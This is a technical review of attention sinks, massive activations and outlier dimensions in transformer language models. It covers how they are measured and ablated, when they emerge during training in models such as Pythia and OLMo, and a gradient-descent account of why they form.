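# When Trained Transformers Come to Rely on Attention Sinks and Outlier Dimensions

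## What are attention sinks, massive activations and outlier dimensions, and what would show that a network relies on them?

Almost all of today's large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer's behaviour comes from its weights, often billions of numbers, which training adjusts repeatedly so that the network predicts text a little better each time. Engineers choose the network's layout but not what forms inside it during training. Researchers keep finding the same two odd features in trained models. Many attention heads put most of their attention on the first token of the text, whatever that token is, and a few coordinates of the internal state are hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest.

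Attention sinks, massive activations and outlier dimensions are a practical problem because extreme values make it hard to run a model in low-precision arithmetic. Deleting them from a trained model can also ruin it, which is why many papers call them essential. Whether that description is right depends on the experiment used to support it.

### The parts of a transformer

Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Many models place a special beginning-of-sequence token (BOS), which has no content of its own, at the front. The first token is not always BOS, though, because developers usually join all training documents end to end and cut the result into equal chunks, so a chunk can begin in the middle of a sentence (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024, *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*).

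Each token becomes a vector, with perhaps 512 numbers in a small research model and several thousand in a large one. This vector is the token's residual stream, and each coordinate of it is a channel. The network then applies a stack of layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block moves information between positions, while the feed-forward block works on each position separately. In the now standard pre-norm layout, a block F normalizes its input and adds its raw output back to the stream:

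h ← h + F(RMSNorm(h))

Since blocks only add to the stream, a huge value that one block writes stays there until another block writes its opposite. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) shows that in the open Llama and Qwen models, one or two early blocks write the extreme values, which persist through the middle of the network until one or a few late blocks cancel them.

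RMSNorm divides a vector by its root-mean-square size and multiplies each channel by a learned gain g:

RMSNorm(h) = g · h / rms(h), where rms(h) = √((h₁² + … + h_d²) / d)

With four channels and a gain of 1, the vector (1, 1, 1, 1) has an rms of 1 and comes out unchanged. The vector (100, 1, 1, 1) has an rms of about 50 and comes out as roughly (2, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02). One very large channel therefore shrinks the others towards zero, and the block receives nearly the same vector whatever the others contained. Making the large channel ten times larger would hardly change the result.

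In attention, each position produces a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v. A head working at position i scores every position j up to and including its own, and turns the scores into weights with the softmax function:

sⱼ = q · kⱼ / √d_head, and aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sᵢ))

An attention head's output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight aⱼ. A causal mask stops each token from attending to later ones, so the first token can attend only to itself, while every later token can attend to the first.

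Most of the models in this literature learn through an optimizer called AdamW. At each step it changes a weight w as follows:

w ← w − η (m / √v + λw)

Here η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the weight's recent gradients, and v (unrelated to the value vectors) is a running average of their squares. Dividing by √v means that a weight with small but steady gradients moves about as fast as one with large gradients. The term λw is weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weight towards zero. With η = 0.0004 and λ = 0.1, the starting values in the small models that Gu and colleagues trained, decay removes 0.004% of a weight per step. Over 20,000 steps at a constant learning rate, a weight with no gradient would fall to about 45% of its starting size.

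### The softmax budget

Softmax can lead a head to attend to a token with nothing in it, because the attention weights must all be positive and add up to one. Suppose a head is computing its output at token B in the sequence BOS, A, B, and nothing in the sequence is useful to it. The best output would be zero, but the head can't produce it by giving every token zero attention.

Suppose a head's value vectors are (0.01, 0) for BOS, (2, 1) for A and (−1, 3) for B. If all three scores are equal, each weight is one third and the head adds about (0.34, 1.33) to the residual stream, which is noise. If the score of BOS rises to 5 while the others stay at 0, BOS gets 98.7% of the weight and A and B get 0.7% each. The weights still sum to one, but the output shrinks to about (0.02, 0.03), some 44 times smaller.

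Shrinking the value vectors of A and B would also bring the head's output close to zero here. But the head computes all its values with one fixed matrix, and in another text it may have to copy something from tokens just like A and B. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, cites a real head that other researchers found in Gemma 7B, which responds to an apostrophe and otherwise attends to BOS.

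This explanation goes back to Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), who named the phenomenon in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They also proposed that the first token becomes the sink because it is the one token that every later position can see. Measurements fit the toy example fairly well. In LLaMA3-8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens. Its keys are short too, but it still gets high scores because its key points in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries.

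The softmax formula forces the attention weights to sum to 1, but a small change removes this constraint. Adding 1 to the softmax denominator, a proposal that Xiao and colleagues credit to Evan Miller, lets all the weights approach zero together. In the example, scores of −5 for all three positions would then give each position a weight of about 0.7%, so the weights would sum to only about 2%.

### Counting attention sinks

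An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention regardless of its content. High attention alone is not enough to make a token a sink, because a head that looks up the subject of a verb should attend strongly to the subject. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines a sink by the mismatch between how much attention a token gets and how little it contributes.

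The most common measure is the sink rate of Gu and colleagues. For each head, they average the attention that all positions give to the first token. A head counts as a sink head if this average exceeds 0.3, and the sink rate is the share of the model's heads that do. They use texts of 64 tokens because the sink rate tends to fall as texts get longer. A head that spread its attention evenly over such a text would average about 0.07, so the threshold is roughly four times that.

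On this measure, LLaMA3-8B has a sink rate of 99% and the older GPT2-XL has 77%. LLaMA3-8B's rate is still 91% when its input is random tokens instead of real text, which is good evidence that position matters more than meaning. But if the input is one token repeated 64 times, the rate in the Llama and Mistral models falls to zero, because every position then has the same internal state as the first and the attention spreads over all of them.

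Gu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose the threshold, and other papers use different ones, so sink counts from two papers are comparable only if both use the same criterion. Under one criterion in the survey, a token is a sink if it collects more than 1,000 times the attention of the average token. Each position distributes one unit of attention, so the average token collects one unit, and no text shorter than 1,000 tokens can contain a sink under this criterion.

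### Massive activations and outlier dimensions

A massive activation is a very large value in one channel at one token. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) count a value as massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median in the same layer's output. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest reaches about 2,600 against a median of 0.2. At most four of the roughly 40,000 values in their short test sentence qualify, all in channels 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. These massive values hardly vary with the input. Across 100 texts, the largest averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141.

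An outlier dimension is a channel with large activations at many tokens, but papers define it differently. Sun, Chen and colleagues use a rule from work on low-precision inference, which requires magnitudes above 6 in more than a quarter of layers and at more than 6% of tokens. *BERT Busters* (2021), a study of an older family of language models, uses weights instead of activations. It flags a channel when both learned parameters of its normalization layer lie at least three standard deviations from the mean in at least half of the layers. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) considers only the last layer, uses the top 1% of values as its cut-off, and traces these channels to a tendency to predict frequent words. These three rules probably don't all pick out the same channels.

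Sinks and massive activations tend to occur at the same tokens, and the RMSNorm example shows how a massive activation can support a sink. A token with a giant channel enters every attention block as nearly the same vector, so its key is nearly constant and a head can learn queries that match it in any text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues describe this mechanism in detail, but they also trained models that kept their sinks with far smaller activations, so it is not the only way sinks can form.

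Outlier dimensions are less closely tied to the other two structures. Using a definition from earlier work, Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which carried massive activations. But in the much larger Qwen3-235B, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that channel 1423 is massive at the first token and also unusually large at most others. Their paper, *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, calls outlier dimensions "residual sinks" and suggests that they may share a function with attention sinks. It also examines GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, whose attention has a built-in learnable sink. GPT-OSS has no sinks on real tokens and no massive activations, but it still has outlier dimensions. For the older BERT-type models, *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) reports that the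 size of the outlier channels correlates with attention to special tokens. The three structures are related, but evidence about one does not necessarily apply to another.

### Measuring size

*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) tracks the sink token's vector through training with four quantities. The first three are the size of a single channel, the ratio of the largest channel to the median channel, and the rms of the whole token, which is the number RMSNorm divides by. The fourth is isolation, the largest ratio between any channel and the next smaller one when channels are ranked by size. An isolation near 1 means that sizes fall off smoothly, while a high value means that a few channels are much larger than the rest.

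These can move in opposite directions. Here is an invented token with five channels at two checkpoints, that is, saved copies of the network from two moments in training:

| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Channels, ranked | 200, 100, 50, 25, 10 | 150, 120, 3, 2, 1 |
| Largest channel | 200 | 150 |
| Median channel | 50 | 3 |
| Max-to-median ratio | 4 | 50 |
| Token rms | 103 | 86 |
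| Isolation | 2.5 | 40 |

The ratio rises more than tenfold while the largest channel shrinks by a quarter, only because the median channel collapses. McClendon and colleagues saw this in a real model with 51 million parameters, where the ratio in one layer climbed steadily to about 400 even though the largest channel peaked around step 20,000 and then declined. In a plot of the ratio alone, the massive activation would appear to be still growing.

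They also drop the fixed cut-off of 100, because small models show the same pattern at lower values. Instead, they take the largest channel at the sink token, in the layer where the ratio is highest. This rule always picks a channel, even in a model where none stands out, so they report isolation alongside it.

### Presence, reliance and necessity

This report distinguishes three claims about sinks and outliers. Presence means that a network has the structure, reliance means that the network's performance depends on it, and necessity means that no comparable network could do without it. A network can have the structure without relying on it, and can rely on it even if a comparable network could perform equally well without it.

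Researchers can tell whether these features are present by computing the quantities above at a series of training checkpoints. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) tracks attention to the first token and the relative size of that token's vector, and *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) counts BOS sink heads at ten points in the training of three models with about a billion parameters or more. The choice of measure can change when sinks appear to form. A simple test is whether every position in a head gives its highest weight to the first token, but *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found that this misses heads that are still becoming sinks. It instead looked for heads whose attention to the first token rises at every position between two checkpoints. Counting sink heads, however accurately, doesn't show what would happen without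 them.

The test for reliance is ablation, which means removing or replacing the structure in a trained model while leaving everything else unchanged, and measuring how much worse the predictions get. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, call this kind of quantity "necessity" rather than reliance. They also use a control worth copying, in which they delete a random set of components of the same number and type and count only the damage beyond what that deletion causes.

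The result of a removal test depends a good deal on what is removed. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a model may depend heavily on the BOS token even though many individual sink heads are expendable. Redundancy can also hide reliance. When McClendon and colleagues deleted one of the three main sink channels in an early checkpoint of Pythia-410m, a small open model, attention to the sink barely changed. Deleting all three together had about three times the summed effect of deleting each one separately.

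Testing whether transformers need such a structure requires training a new network with the structure blocked, or with a design that gives it no purpose, and checking whether it performs as well. Sun, Chen and colleagues did this with a small GPT-2 whose attention had explicit bias terms, and Gu and colleagues did it with sigmoid attention, whose weights need not sum to one. Both groups got models that had no massive activations and performed as well or nearly as well. One such success refutes a general claim of necessity, but a failure is much weaker evidence because the training recipe may have caused it. For example, Qiu and colleagues found that a model without RMSNorm diverged at their usual learning rate but trained, though poorly, at a lower one.

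The other way to establish necessity is to prove it, which Ran-Milo does for a narrow case. The task resembles what the apostrophe head does. The model must output the average of the tokens so far at a trigger token, and zero everywhere else. Any single-layer softmax model that gets the error close enough to zero must, with high probability, put nearly all its attention on BOS at every non-trigger position. For deeper models, the theorem guarantees only that some layer does this at some non-trigger position. Ran-Milo also constructs an attention layer that uses ReLU in place of softmax and solves the task perfectly with no sink. The proof therefore shows that softmax models need a sink to do this task accurately, which does not conflict with the sigmoid models that Gu and colleagues trained.

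### Why zero and average give different answers

The result of ablating massive activations depends on the value that replaces them. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set four of them to zero in LLaMA2-7B, the model's predictions collapsed. Setting the same four to their average values changed its accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points.

Both results are correct, but the experiments test different things. A massive activation is nearly the same for every text, so replacing it with its average removes only its small variations, and the result shows that these variations carry nothing important. Setting the activation to zero removes the constant value itself. Replacing it with its value from another text, a method called resample ablation, would have a similar effect to using the average, for the same reason.

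An experiment that replaces a massive activation with its average needs to specify which values are averaged. Sun, Chen and colleagues averaged each massive activation over texts, at the tokens where it occurs. Replacing it with the channel's average over all tokens would in effect delete it, because one value of 2,500 in a text of 4,096 tokens adds only about 0.6 to that average.

Setting a channel to zero has its own problem, because it can also change the other channels after normalization. RMSNorm turns the earlier vector (100, 1, 1, 1) into (2, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02), but if the first channel is set to zero, the output becomes (0, 1.15, 1.15, 1.15). The next block then receives the other three channels at almost 60 times their previous size, which it may never have received at that token in training. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*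 (2024) calls zero ablation the more aggressive method for a similar reason, since it can push later components outside their normal range even when the deleted part was irrelevant.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate the two effects. Deletion is the loss of information about the input. Spoofing is the harm the replacement value does by feeding misleading information into later computation. To minimize spoofing, they search for the constant that hurts the model least. On a name-completion task in the small version of GPT-2, this constant did 11% as much damage as zero and 33% as much as the mean, for the median component, so most of the damage from zero ablation on this task was spoofing.

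Optimal ablation does not settle whether a network relies on massive activations, however. It replaces a value with the best constant, and a massive activation is already almost constant, so the replacement would be close to the original and do almost no damage. The method measures reliance on information, and a massive activation carries hardly any. To test reliance on the constant itself, an experimenter has to remove it and accept some spoofing, which is a reason to be cautious about the size of a collapse after zeroing.

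## When in training do they appear?

A freshly initialized transformer has neither sinks nor massive activations. Both form during pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Later training changes little, at least for sinks. Gu and colleagues measured a sink rate of 92.5% in LLaMA2-7B and 92.9% in the chat model Meta made from it.

Researchers estimate when these structures appear by examining checkpoints, and they report the time in steps, in tokens or as a fraction of the run. The choice of unit can greatly affect how early a structure seems to appear. A step is one update of the weights, computed on a batch of text. In Pythia, a family of open models that EleutherAI released for studies like these, a step covers about 2.1 million tokens and a run lasts 143,000 steps, or 300 billion tokens. Step 1,000 therefore comes after about 2.1 billion tokens,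 or 0.7% of training. In OLMo 1B, which trained on about 3 trillion tokens, the same amount of text is less than 0.1% of the run.

### Sinks in small models

Gu and colleagues conducted the first systematic study of when sinks form. They could not repeat the training of a real Llama model, so they trained small models with the same design. Their default model has 10 layers with 8 heads each, a residual stream of 768 channels, and about 60 million parameters outside the embeddings. They trained it for 20,000 steps on batches of 1 million tokens, passing about four times over a 5-billion-token sample of the Pile, a public text collection. The learning rate rose to its peak of 0.0004 over the first 100 steps and then declined along a cosine curve.

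Sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000, after 1 to 2 billion tokens (5–10% of the run), and kept getting stronger. By the end, 18% of the heads, or about 15 of the 80, counted as sink heads.

Sinks appear in the Pythia models after a similar number of tokens. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) followed the versions with 410 million and 6.9 billion parameters from step 1 to the end of training. In both, sinks and massive activations emerged together at around step 1,000 and remained synchronized from then on. Model size doesn't seem to have much effect on when they appear, since the larger model is about 17 times the size of the smaller.

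Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues saw a third change at the same moment, which they call compression. The vectors of all the tokens in a text, taken together, come to vary mostly along a single direction. They prove that one sufficiently long vector is enough to produce compression, so it has to appear when the first token's vector becomes huge, and it isn't independent evidence about timing.

*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* reports much the same from newly trained models with the Pythia-410M design, where attention to the first token rises sharply in the middle and late layers. But a head that has started to attend to the first token may still be changing in other ways. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) follows Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m through 13 checkpoints and measures how far a head's matrices can amplify a signal before it dies away.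 Across all heads, this capacity showed no unusual drop through 1.1 billion tokens, and the drop did not pass half its final size until 8.4 billion. In 202 of 213 sink heads that ended up with reduced capacity, the attention pattern reached half its final strength before the reduction did, or at the same checkpoint.

### Three models with a billion parameters

The most detailed timeline is in Yongzhong Xu's *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, which compares Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE at up to ten checkpoints each. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel feed-forward blocks, so it uses only about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters per token.

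The table gives the share of heads that meet Xu's criterion for a sink head, which is different from the sink rate. The test texts are 256 tokens long and mostly random. For each head, Xu divides its attention to the first token by a baseline for the other positions, and counts it as a sink head if the result is at least 30 and higher than for any rival pattern, such as attending to the previous token. If the baseline is the average over the other positions, a head needs to put a little over 10% of its attention on the first token to reach 30.

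| Tokens seen | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0% | – | – |
| 6 billion | 11% | – | – |
| 20–23 billion | 30% | 0% | 3.5% |
| 52 billion | – | 0% | – |
| 80 billion | 46% | – | – |
| 104–117 billion | – | 7% | 42% |
| 264–300 billion | 58% (end) | 70% | – |
| 419 billion | – | – | 51% |
| 838 billion | – | – | 70% |
| 1,350–1,677 billion | – | 81% | 72% |
| 3,048–3,355 billion | – | 81% (end) | 74% |
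| 5,117 billion | – | – | 76% (end) |

In Pythia and OLMoE, the share climbs gradually. In OLMo, it stays at zero for a long time, then reaches 7% at 117 billion tokens (3.8% of training) and 70% at the next checkpoint, at 264 billion tokens (8.7% of training).

Xu calls this jump a sharp phase transition, but the two checkpoints are too far apart to show that. They are separated by 70,000 steps and 147 billion tokens, about half as many tokens as Pythia's entire training used. A steady climb over that stretch would give the same two measurements as a sudden jump. OLMo's rise was still steeper than OLMoE's. OLMo gained 63 percentage points while its token count slightly more than doubled, whereas OLMoE gained at most 32 points in its fastest comparable stretch, from 41 to 104 billion tokens.

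OLMo also differs from the other models in when sinks begin. Sinks appeared at around 2 billion tokens in the models of Gu and colleagues and in two Pythia models, somewhere between 1 and 6 billion in Pythia 1B, and before 20 billion in OLMoE, whose first public checkpoint already has some. The tables for OLMo show none through 52 billion tokens, although Xu's text mentions a first sink head at 10 billion, which the tables contradict. The three models differ in architecture, training corpus and length of training, so the comparison can't show why sinks were delayed in OLMo.

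### Sinks and induction heads

Xu's main question was whether sinks form at the same time as induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If the text contains A B and later A again, an induction head attends from the second A to the B that followed the first, and raises the probability that B comes next. Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 that small models acquire these heads fairly abruptly, at the same time as a bump appears in the loss curve and the models get better at using earlier context. Sinks could plausibly be part of the same event.

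Xu finds that attention sinks and induction heads do not appear at the same time, at least in OLMo and OLMoE. OLMo had three induction heads at 23 billion tokens, but half of its heads were not sinks until 264 billion, 11.5 times as many tokens. For OLMoE, the figures are 20 and 419 billion, a factor of 21. Pythia had both induction heads and its first sinks at 6 billion tokens, but Xu used no checkpoints between 1 and 6 billion, so the order in which they appeared is unknown.

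The factor of 10 to 20 depends heavily on the choice of milestones, because it compares the arrival of three heads with that of more than a hundred. OLMoE already had about nine sink heads at 20 billion tokens, the same checkpoint where its induction heads are first visible. A fairer comparison uses groups of similar size. OLMo had at least 30 heads that attend strongly to their own position by 52 billion tokens. By 117 billion, it also had at least 30 that attend to the previous token, but only 19 sink heads. OLMoE had 30 of each of these non-sink kinds by 20 billion tokens, and sinks passed 10% of its heads, or about 26, by 41 billion. Sinks still come later in this comparison, but by a factor of perhaps two to five.

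The threshold also affects the date assigned to a single head. Xu tracked each head's participation ratio, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which its output varies. In the sink heads plotted, this ratio was already elevated two to four checkpoints before the head met the sink criterion. The same happens in induction heads, so it is a sign of specialization in general rather than of sinks in particular. Still, it suggests that the dates in the table mark a late point in a longer process.

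Each of the three models comes from a single training run, which is a weakness because the details of sink formation vary between runs. When McClendon and colleagues changed only the random seed, both the layer in which the massive activation first appeared and the position of the sink changed. Another weakness is that Xu's test texts are artificial, and nobody has checked whether the same dates hold on natural text.

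### Which layers come first

In Pythia 1B, sinks formed first in the middle and later layers rather than spreading upwards from the input. The model has 16 layers, numbered from 0, and its first 14 sink heads appeared at step 3,000, scattered over layers 6–8 and 10–14. Layer 4 had none at that point, but 7 of its 8 heads were sinks at step 10,000 and all 8 were by the end of training. Layers 0 to 3 never acquired any.

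OLMoE's first sinks were in layers 7–10 and 12–13. Layer 2 had none until 2.5 trillion tokens, about halfway through training. Xu describes the general pattern as sinks forming from the middle layers outward, which fits these two models well but OLMo less well. At 117 billion tokens, all 19 of OLMo's sink heads were in layers 3–5, low in the network, and sinks then spread mostly upwards.

In all three models, layers 0 and 1 had no sink heads at any checkpoint. Xu concludes that this comes from the architecture rather than training, since the first layer reads raw token embeddings, which don't yet contain information from other positions. Xiao and colleagues had also noticed the absence of sinks in the first two layers of Llama-2-7B, where heads attend mostly to nearby tokens.

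It can't be a general rule, though. LLaMA3-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 in all. The sink rate of 99% that Gu and colleagues measured leaves only about 10 heads without a sink, and the first two layers alone contain 64. Most of those 64 must therefore be sink heads, at least on the shorter texts and by the criterion that Gu and colleagues use. (LLaMA2-7B, at 92.5%, has about 77 heads without a sink, which leaves enough room for the gap that Xiao and colleagues saw.)

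The BOS token may account for the exception. When Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) removed it from the input of LLaMA3.1-8B in *How Attention Sinks Emerge in Large Language Models*, the sink in layer 1 disappeared and a new one formed on the first ordinary token one layer later. A network can recognize BOS from its embedding alone, but an ordinary token's embedding doesn't show its position, so the network needs some attention and feed-forward computation to work out that the token comes first.

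### A sink that moved

Peng and colleagues also trained a mixture-of-experts model from scratch, with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token. Its attention pattern changed less regularly than Xu's curves. Within the first 15 billion training tokens, a sink formed on the first token in the middle layers, with a weaker one on the second token. At about 230 billion training tokens it began to fade, and attention from layer 2 onwards concentrated instead on the first several tokens. This broader pattern lasted until at least 460 billion training tokens. The sink then moved to the second token alone. After a fairly small number of further steps it returned to the first, now starting in the early layers, and stayed there.

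The start in the middle layers and the later spread towards the input agree with what Xu saw in OLMoE, but the fading does not. In Xu's three models, the number of sink heads only grew, and no head stopped being a sink. Xu could have missed a similar episode, though, because the OLMoE checkpoints are more than 300 billion tokens apart from 104 billion tokens onwards. The comparison is also one run against three, and the runs differ in size and data.

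The usual sink rate can mislead during training because it measures only attention to the first token. In the middle part of this run, someone using it could have concluded that sinks were disappearing when the attention had spread to neighbouring positions. Peng and colleagues also propose that the stage of the sink could indicate how far a model's pretraining has converged, but this is so far a hypothesis based on a single model.

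### The growth curve of massive activations

Massive activations start at about the same time as sinks in Pythia, but their size is a matter of degree, so how they grow is more informative than when they start. Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025) measured this growth in nine Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*. At 37 or more checkpoints per model, they computed each layer's ratio of the largest activation to the median, averaged over ten texts. By the end of training, the highest ratio was 83 in the smallest model, 2,350 in the 1.4-billion-parameter model and 3,200 in the largest.

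The ratio follows one of two patterns, depending on the layer. In Pythia 1B (layers numbered from 1), it rises fast in layers 1 to 3 and in layer 16, peaks, and then declines towards a lower level. In layers 4 to 15, it grows roughly logarithmically until the end of training. The other Pythia models show similar patterns, most clearly those with 410 million parameters or more. The early peaks occur within the first 60,000 steps, or 42% of training. Ratios are far higher in the middle layers, which makes sense if an early block writes the massive activation and a late block cancels it.

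One formula with five adjustable numbers fits both patterns:

f(t) = A · e^(−λx) · ln x + K, where x = γt + t₀

Here t is the training step and f(t) is the ratio. The logarithm produces the rise, and the exponential factor then pulls the curve back down towards its eventual level, K. A sets the height of the rise, while γ and t₀ convert training steps into the rescaled time x. In this formula λ is a fitted rate of decline, not the weight-decay coefficient, which is also written λ.

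To find the peak, take the derivative with respect to t and set it to zero:

f′(t) = Aγ · e^(−λx) · (1/x − λ ln x) = 0

The factor in front is never zero, so the bracket must be. That gives 1/x = λ ln x, or

λx · ln x = 1

For λ = 0.1, this means x · ln x = 10, so x ≈ 5.7 (5.73 × ln 5.73 ≈ 10). The bracket is positive for smaller x and negative for larger x, so with A and γ positive, the curve rises up to this point and then falls.

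The peak comes at step t = (x − t₀)/γ. If t₀ is 1 and x grows by 1 every 10,000 steps, the peak comes at about step 47,000, and a Pythia run would show a rise and then a decline. If x grows by 1 only every 50,000 steps, the peak comes at about step 236,000, long after Pythia's training has ended, and the run would show only a rise. The same formula can therefore describe both kinds of layer.

### What the fit does not explain

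The five-parameter law fits the data very well, with a mean R² (the share of the variation that the curve reproduces) of 0.984 across 188 layers. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues also tried simpler curves from engineering that describe how a system settles after a sudden push. The simplest fit badly. A more flexible one generally fit worse than the five-parameter law, although for one model size its average R² came within 0.005 of the law's.

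A high R² is fairly easy to reach here, because each series is smooth with a few dozen points, and a curve with five free parameters can follow many smooth shapes that rise and perhaps fall. The curve was also fitted to each layer's whole history, which is a weaker test than fitting the first half of training and predicting the rest.

The law is also unreliable beyond the end of the data. It predicts that the middle layers will peak after the data end, but only because the fitting procedure restricted λ to positive values. Any curve with a positive λ eventually turns back toward K, whatever the data look like. Nobody has seen such a peak in the middle layers of these models.

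Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues then tried to predict each layer's five parameters from design features such as the model's width, its number of heads and the layer's position. On layers held out from the fitting, their best method reached an R² of 0.85 for the final level K and 0.66 for λ, but only 0.06 for γ, which has the most influence on when the ratio peaks. The design of a Pythia model therefore predicts the ratio's final level fairly well, but not when it peaks. All the layers come from one model family, in which width, depth and number of heads tend to grow together, so even the better predictions may not carry over to other designs.

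Most importantly, the formula doesn't explain what causes the ratio to change. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues say they have no theoretical reason for its form. Because it describes the ratio of the largest activation to the median, it also can't show whether the largest activation is growing or the median is shrinking. When members of the same team later tracked the largest activation itself, they traced its peak to weight decay, which is not in the formula.

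The ratio also doesn't capture a slower change. In Pythia-410m, McClendon and colleagues found that the ratio had largely settled by about step 10,000, or 7% of training. Isolation, the size of the gap between the few largest channels and the rest, kept growing throughout training, from near 1 to about 17. Early in training, the largest channel is already much larger than the typical one, but many channels of intermediate size lie between them. These shrink later, leaving a small group much larger than the rest.

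The raw size of the largest activations can keep growing for much longer than any Pythia run lasted. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) includes four checkpoints of Ling-mini, from 5 trillion to 20 trillion training tokens. The largest activation anywhere in the model rose from 7,648 to 9,024, then 9,600 and finally 10,240, a gain of 34% while the training data quadrupled. Even at the first of these checkpoints, the model had seen more than 16 times as much text as any Pythia model. The developers may have changed the training recipe between checkpoints, so longer training is not necessarily the cause.

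### Outlier dimensions

Kovaleva and colleagues made the earliest attempt to date any of these structures in *BERT Busters*, which studied outlier dimensions. They trained BERT-medium (8 layers, 512 channels) and saved it every 2,000 steps. After about 50,000 of 250,000 steps, the normalization layers' learned parameters in one channel began to diverge from those in the other channels. The training loss began to fall at about the same point, which suggested that the outlier might be linked to the start of real learning.

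*Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* points out that warm-up, the opening period in which the learning rate rises from near zero, ended at the same step as those two changes. A higher learning rate could have caused both without either one causing the other. In the models of Gu and colleagues, warm-up ended at step 100, at least 900 steps before the first sinks appeared, so its end is not an obvious explanation for them.

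For Pythia, *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* finds a sizable number of outlier dimensions in the last layer from step 3,000 onwards (about 6 billion tokens, or 2% of training). Sinks and massive activations appear slightly earlier in Pythia-410M and Pythia-6.9B, but the criteria are too different for the order to mean much. The only other model with public checkpoints that the study could use was OLMo 2 13B, where the outlier dimensions were already firmly established at the first available checkpoint.

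## Why does gradient descent produce them?

Gradient descent moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, so an explanation of sinks and massive activations has to show how a series of small steps produces them. The softmax budget explains why an idle head benefits from a sink, but not why the sink token's value vectors shrink, why its residual stream grows so large, or which change comes first. The survey by Su and colleagues covers a range of theories about sinks but lists only one under training dynamics. Most of the others describe how a trained network works.

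### Sinks and small values reinforce each other

Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, developed that theory on an artificial task called Bigram-Backcopy, which is simple enough to analyse mathematically. Each sequence starts with BOS and continues with characters from a vocabulary of 64. After most characters, the next one is random, with probabilities that depend only on the current character and come from Shakespeare's text. Three common characters (t, e and the space) are triggers. The character after a trigger is always a copy of the character before the trigger, so "at" is always followed by "a".

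A transformer with one layer and one attention head learns this almost perfectly. The feed-forward block predicts the random transitions, which depend only on the current character, while the head does the copying, which requires information from earlier in the sequence. When Guo and colleagues zeroed the head's output, copying failed but the other predictions did not change. The head is active at the triggers and dormant at the other 61 characters, where it attends mainly to BOS.

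At a dormant position, the feed-forward block already gives the right answer, so anything the head adds is noise. Take a simplified model in which BOS gets an attention score of α and each of the n other tokens gets a score of 0. Its output for the next character, before the final softmax, is

log p + [e^α / (e^α + n)] · β + [1 / (e^α + n)] · (v₁ + … + vₙ)

where p holds the correct probabilities, β is the value vector of BOS, and v₁ to vₙ are the value vectors of the other tokens. Training can reduce the noise in two ways. Raising α shrinks the last term, and making β harmless takes care of the middle one. For that, β doesn't have to reach zero. A vector with the same number in every coordinate raises the scores of all 64 characters equally, which softmax ignores. As β moves from a random starting point towards such a vector, it becomes about eight times shorter (√64).

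Each change speeds up the other. The gradient on β is proportional to the attention that BOS receives, so a stronger sink makes β harmless faster. The less noise β adds, the more the loss falls when attention moves from the other tokens to BOS.

The theory also predicts how fast the sink grows. Once α is large, the remaining noise is proportional to e^(−α), and the extra loss is proportional to the square of the noise. The gradient on α therefore fades as e^(−2α):

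dα/dt = c · e^(−2α), which gives α ≈ ½ ln t + constant

Each tenfold increase in training time adds only about 1.15 to the score of BOS, but the score keeps growing long after the loss has stopped falling noticeably. The trained model's predictions were nearly perfect within 1,000 steps, yet its score for BOS kept rising at about the predicted logarithmic rate until step 10,000 and levelled off only around step 100,000.

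The proof covers only part of the theory. It shows that α grows while β is fixed, and that β becomes harmless while α is fixed, but not how the two change together. For the joint problem, Guo and colleagues show only where training can stop. The possible stopping points include solutions with no sink, in which β exactly cancels the noise from the other tokens. These solutions exist because every text in the simplified model has the same character counts. In real text the counts vary, so no fixed β can cancel the noise in every text, and a high score for BOS is probably the better solution.

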